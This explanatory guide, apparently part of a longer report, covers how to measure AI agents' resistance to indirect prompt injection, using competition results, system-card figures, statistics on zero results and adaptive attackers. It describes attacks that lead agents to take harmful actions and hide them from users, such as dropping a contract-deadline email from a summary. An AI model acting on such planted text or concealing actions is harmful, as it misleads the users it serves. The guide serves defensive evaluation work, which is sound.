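Testing each layer separately also helps. Turning off the screens in the test copy shows how well the model resists by itself. To test a fixed limit, the team can leave the model out and have test software send a forbidden request directly, such as a payment slightly above the maximum. If the payment system accepts it, the limit doesn't work, however well the model behaved in the other tests.

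The runs without planted text measure how much usefulness the agent loses because of the checks. The team should compare the protected agent with an unprotected copy on the same tasks, counting completed tasks, false alarms, delays and questions to the user. If the unprotected copy completes 92 of 100 tasks and the protected one completes 85, the team can look at which tasks changed. Seven failures on supplier forms would suggest that one rule is too strict, and one strict rule is easier to fix than seven unrelated failures.

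### Attacks from 464 people

A team can only test the attacks it thinks of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security.

The competition had 41 scenarios, of which 18 used a tool-calling agent, 15 a coding agent, and 8 an agent that operated a computer through its screen. Participants wrote text for one fixed place in each scenario, such as an email or a code comment. They could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew what action they had to make it take.

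In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. For example, a user asked an agent to look for urgent emails, and the attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked the agent's actions, and a model graded its final reply. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

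The participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the rates.

The attack success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate, which excluded attempts where the user could see some sign of the action. The 16% figure is more relevant to a firm concerned about financial loss, because an attack can cause losses even if the user notices it.

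Dziemian and colleagues regard their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because a real attacker would know much less about the agent's conversation and tools. But people kept finding successful attacks against every model at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, so attacks developed against a weak model are a poor test of a strong one. The researchers published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen and failed on every closed model, so a team whose agent runs on a closed model would learn little from them. The researchers offer to run the larger set on request.

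Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so one failed run doesn't show that an agent resists an attack.

### The zero in the Opus 5 system card

AI companies publish many of their own test results in system cards, documents released alongside a new model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test with 129 browser scenarios. Each scenario made sure the agent would see the attack, and software checked whether the attack worked. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario.

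The agent ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, with and without auto mode. Auto mode combines the probe that scans incoming content with the classifier that reviews actions. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
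| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

The zero attack success rate for Opus 5 reflects the model, the product and auto mode together. Mythos 5 also scored zero with safeguards, although attacks on it succeeded 29.7% of the time without them. Claude Cowork always runs the probe, so no customer uses the unprotected version, but testing that version shows how much depends on the safeguards.

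Claims about the result soon went beyond what the test covered. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, left out auto mode, although the article explained that the zero depended on it. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the attack success rate drops to about zero with auto mode in Claude Code, but the zero in the system card came from Claude Cowork. In the card's coding test, which used the probe without the action classifier, attacks succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios.

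A result of zero also leaves room for a true rate above zero. If each scenario has a chance *p* of breaking, the probability that all 129 hold is (1 − *p*)¹²⁹. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 129 ≈ 2.3%.

If no attack succeeds in a test, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of how high the true success rate could still be. It could be up to about 10% after 30 trials, or about 1% after 300.

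Here *p* is the chance that a scenario breaks at least once in ten attempts. Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would lower the limit to 0.23%, but ten attempts at the same scenario are too similar to be treated as independent. Even the 2.3% assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks an agent will face. A newly invented attack isn't drawn from that sample, so the calculation puts no limit on its chance of success.

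### One attempt and fifteen

The Opus 5 card also reports a test that Gray Swan built from later competition attacks. It had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. Without safeguards against prompt injection, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% for fifteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%.

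If the fifteen attempts on Opus 5 were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%,

not 2.0%. Rounding explains part of the difference. A published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give between 2.2% and 3.7% after fifteen attempts. That range still doesn't include 2.0%, so the attempts probably weren't independent.

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose attacks worked 5.6% of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the rest. The average for a single attempt would be 5.6% ÷ 28 = 0.2%. After fifteen attempts, attacks would have worked 58% of the time in that scenario and still never in the others, for an average of 2.1%. Gray Swan's real results are surely less clear-cut, but any such concentration makes the fifteen-attempt figure lower than it would be if all scenarios were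 equally easy to break.

The gap is larger for weaker models and longer series. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan test, which The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Rate if independent | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
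| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

A single-attempt rate can't be converted into a rate for repeated attempts, so a test has to measure both.

The success rate that matters depends on the attacker. Someone who sends the same poisoned email to 10,000 firms doesn't care which ones fall for it, and at a 0.2% success rate, about 20 would. Someone who wants to rob one particular firm will keep trying, so that firm should look at the success rate after many attempts.

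### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

A fixed test uses the same list of attacks each time, unlike an adaptive test. It is quick to repeat and good for comparing versions, so teams should rerun it whenever they change the model, the harness or a screen.

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its results. Anthropic used two versions of Shade in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Gray Swan trained the older version against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer models. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

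| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probe | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because the attacker improved. Even with the probe on, the newer attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, since Shade trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. That is a fair objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast. But the 2.68% is still weak evidence that the model is robust, because it came from a test with a weaker attacker.

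The browser test is closer to a fixed test. In the September version, which had 110 scenarios, testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. None worked on Fable 5.1 with auto mode, and one worked on Fable 5. This shows that the newer systems resist attacks designed for an older one, but nobody in that test designed attacks against auto mode itself. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) describes an attack, reported by a researcher in August 2026, that worked about 80% of the time on Claude Code's auto mode with Opus 5, although the same combination had scored zero in Trajectory Labs' fixed test.

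An attack success rate of zero on a fixed test rules out only the attacks in that test and others very like them. A new attack can still succeed most of the time, even if the earlier result was correct.

A small team can run a modest adaptive test by taking the planted texts that got furthest, using the logs to see which check stopped each one, and having a person or another model revise them for a set number of rounds. The team should report the number of rounds with the result, as in "no success in 20 rounds", because a claim like "resists adaptive attacks" isn't meaningful without it.

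### Why a result belongs to the model and harness together

The same model can be safe in one harness and easy to attack in another. Most of the INFUSE attacks that succeeded elsewhere failed in Claude Code and Codex CLI. VentureBeat reported a sharper contrast for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards cut the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

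A product may not use the model on its label for every request. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests can divert a request from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The 9.26% in the table is therefore mostly a result for Opus 4.8, though it is still the right number for a customer, who gets both models. The 369 cases are weaker evidence about Fable 5.1 than they seem, because the attacks the classifiers let through may have differed from those they diverted.

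Wrong settings can also distort test results. For Anthropic's earlier cards, Gray Swan ran some tests labelled "without thinking" with extended reasoning still on, because a default had changed. Opus 5's rate in the computer-use test "without thinking" was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% in the September one. The September tests also allowed requests to pass to older models, but the rate with reasoning on fell between the two cards, so the wrong setting probably explains most of the increase. Teams should log the settings that each run actually used.

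A model can become more resistant to prompt injection at one entry point and less resistant at another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that its resistance got worse for text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text arrives inside the user's prompt, so a team testing outside content could easily leave it out.

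### Comparing models

Gray Swan's enlarged test, which Anthropic reports in the September card, allows a more recent comparison between companies. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It excludes models that participants attacked in the competitions, because those models tend to do worse on the resulting attacks.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
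| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved operating a computer through its screen, where the fifteen-attempt rate was 4.1%, compared with zero for agents that called tools.

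Opus 5's fifteen-attempt rate was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in the later edition of the test. The later edition had new scenarios and attacks, and this time some requests could pass to an older model, so comparing the two rates can't show whether the model got worse.

Different tests can also rank the same models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's average success rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol had the highest rate of the three in those tests but the lowest in Gray Swan's July test, with 20.0% after fifteen attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. OpenAI's rate for direct attacks on Sol was only about 0.05%, so quoting it for an agent that reads email would understate OpenAI's indirect rate by a factor of about 75.

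These figures don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that Fable 5.2's system card has its own section on prompt injection. Kurakin and colleagues did test Gemini 4 Argon, but their attack was adaptive and had many more attempts, so their result doesn't belong in the same table.

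These rates can help a team choose a starting model, but even the best of them applies to a generic agent, so the team still has to test its own tools, documents and memory store.

### Checking someone else's claim

A buyer can ask a vendor these questions:

1. Did the test use the product on sale, with the same model version, tools and default settings? If requests can pass to another model, did the test include that?
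2. Which entry points did it cover? A browser test is no evidence about attachments, tool descriptions, pasted text or saved notes.
3. What counted as a success? Ask for the rates at which the agent tried the action and completed it, and whether the attacks included false facts.
4. Who wrote the attacks, and what system were they trying to beat? Attacks that someone wrote for an older model say little about a new defence.
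5. How many attempts did the attacker get, and could they revise the attack after each one?
6. If the result is zero, how many separate scenarios does it cover? Divide 3 by that number.
7. What happens when each safeguard is off? If everything depends on one classifier, a single weakness in it exposes the agent.
8. How many ordinary tasks did the same setup complete, and how often did it raise a false alarm?
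9. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and can an outsider repeat it?
10. What has changed since? A new model, connector or permission calls for a new test.
11. If an attack fools every model in the product, what can it still not do? The vendor should be able to name a limit that the buyer can test without a model, such as a payment that the bank will refuse.
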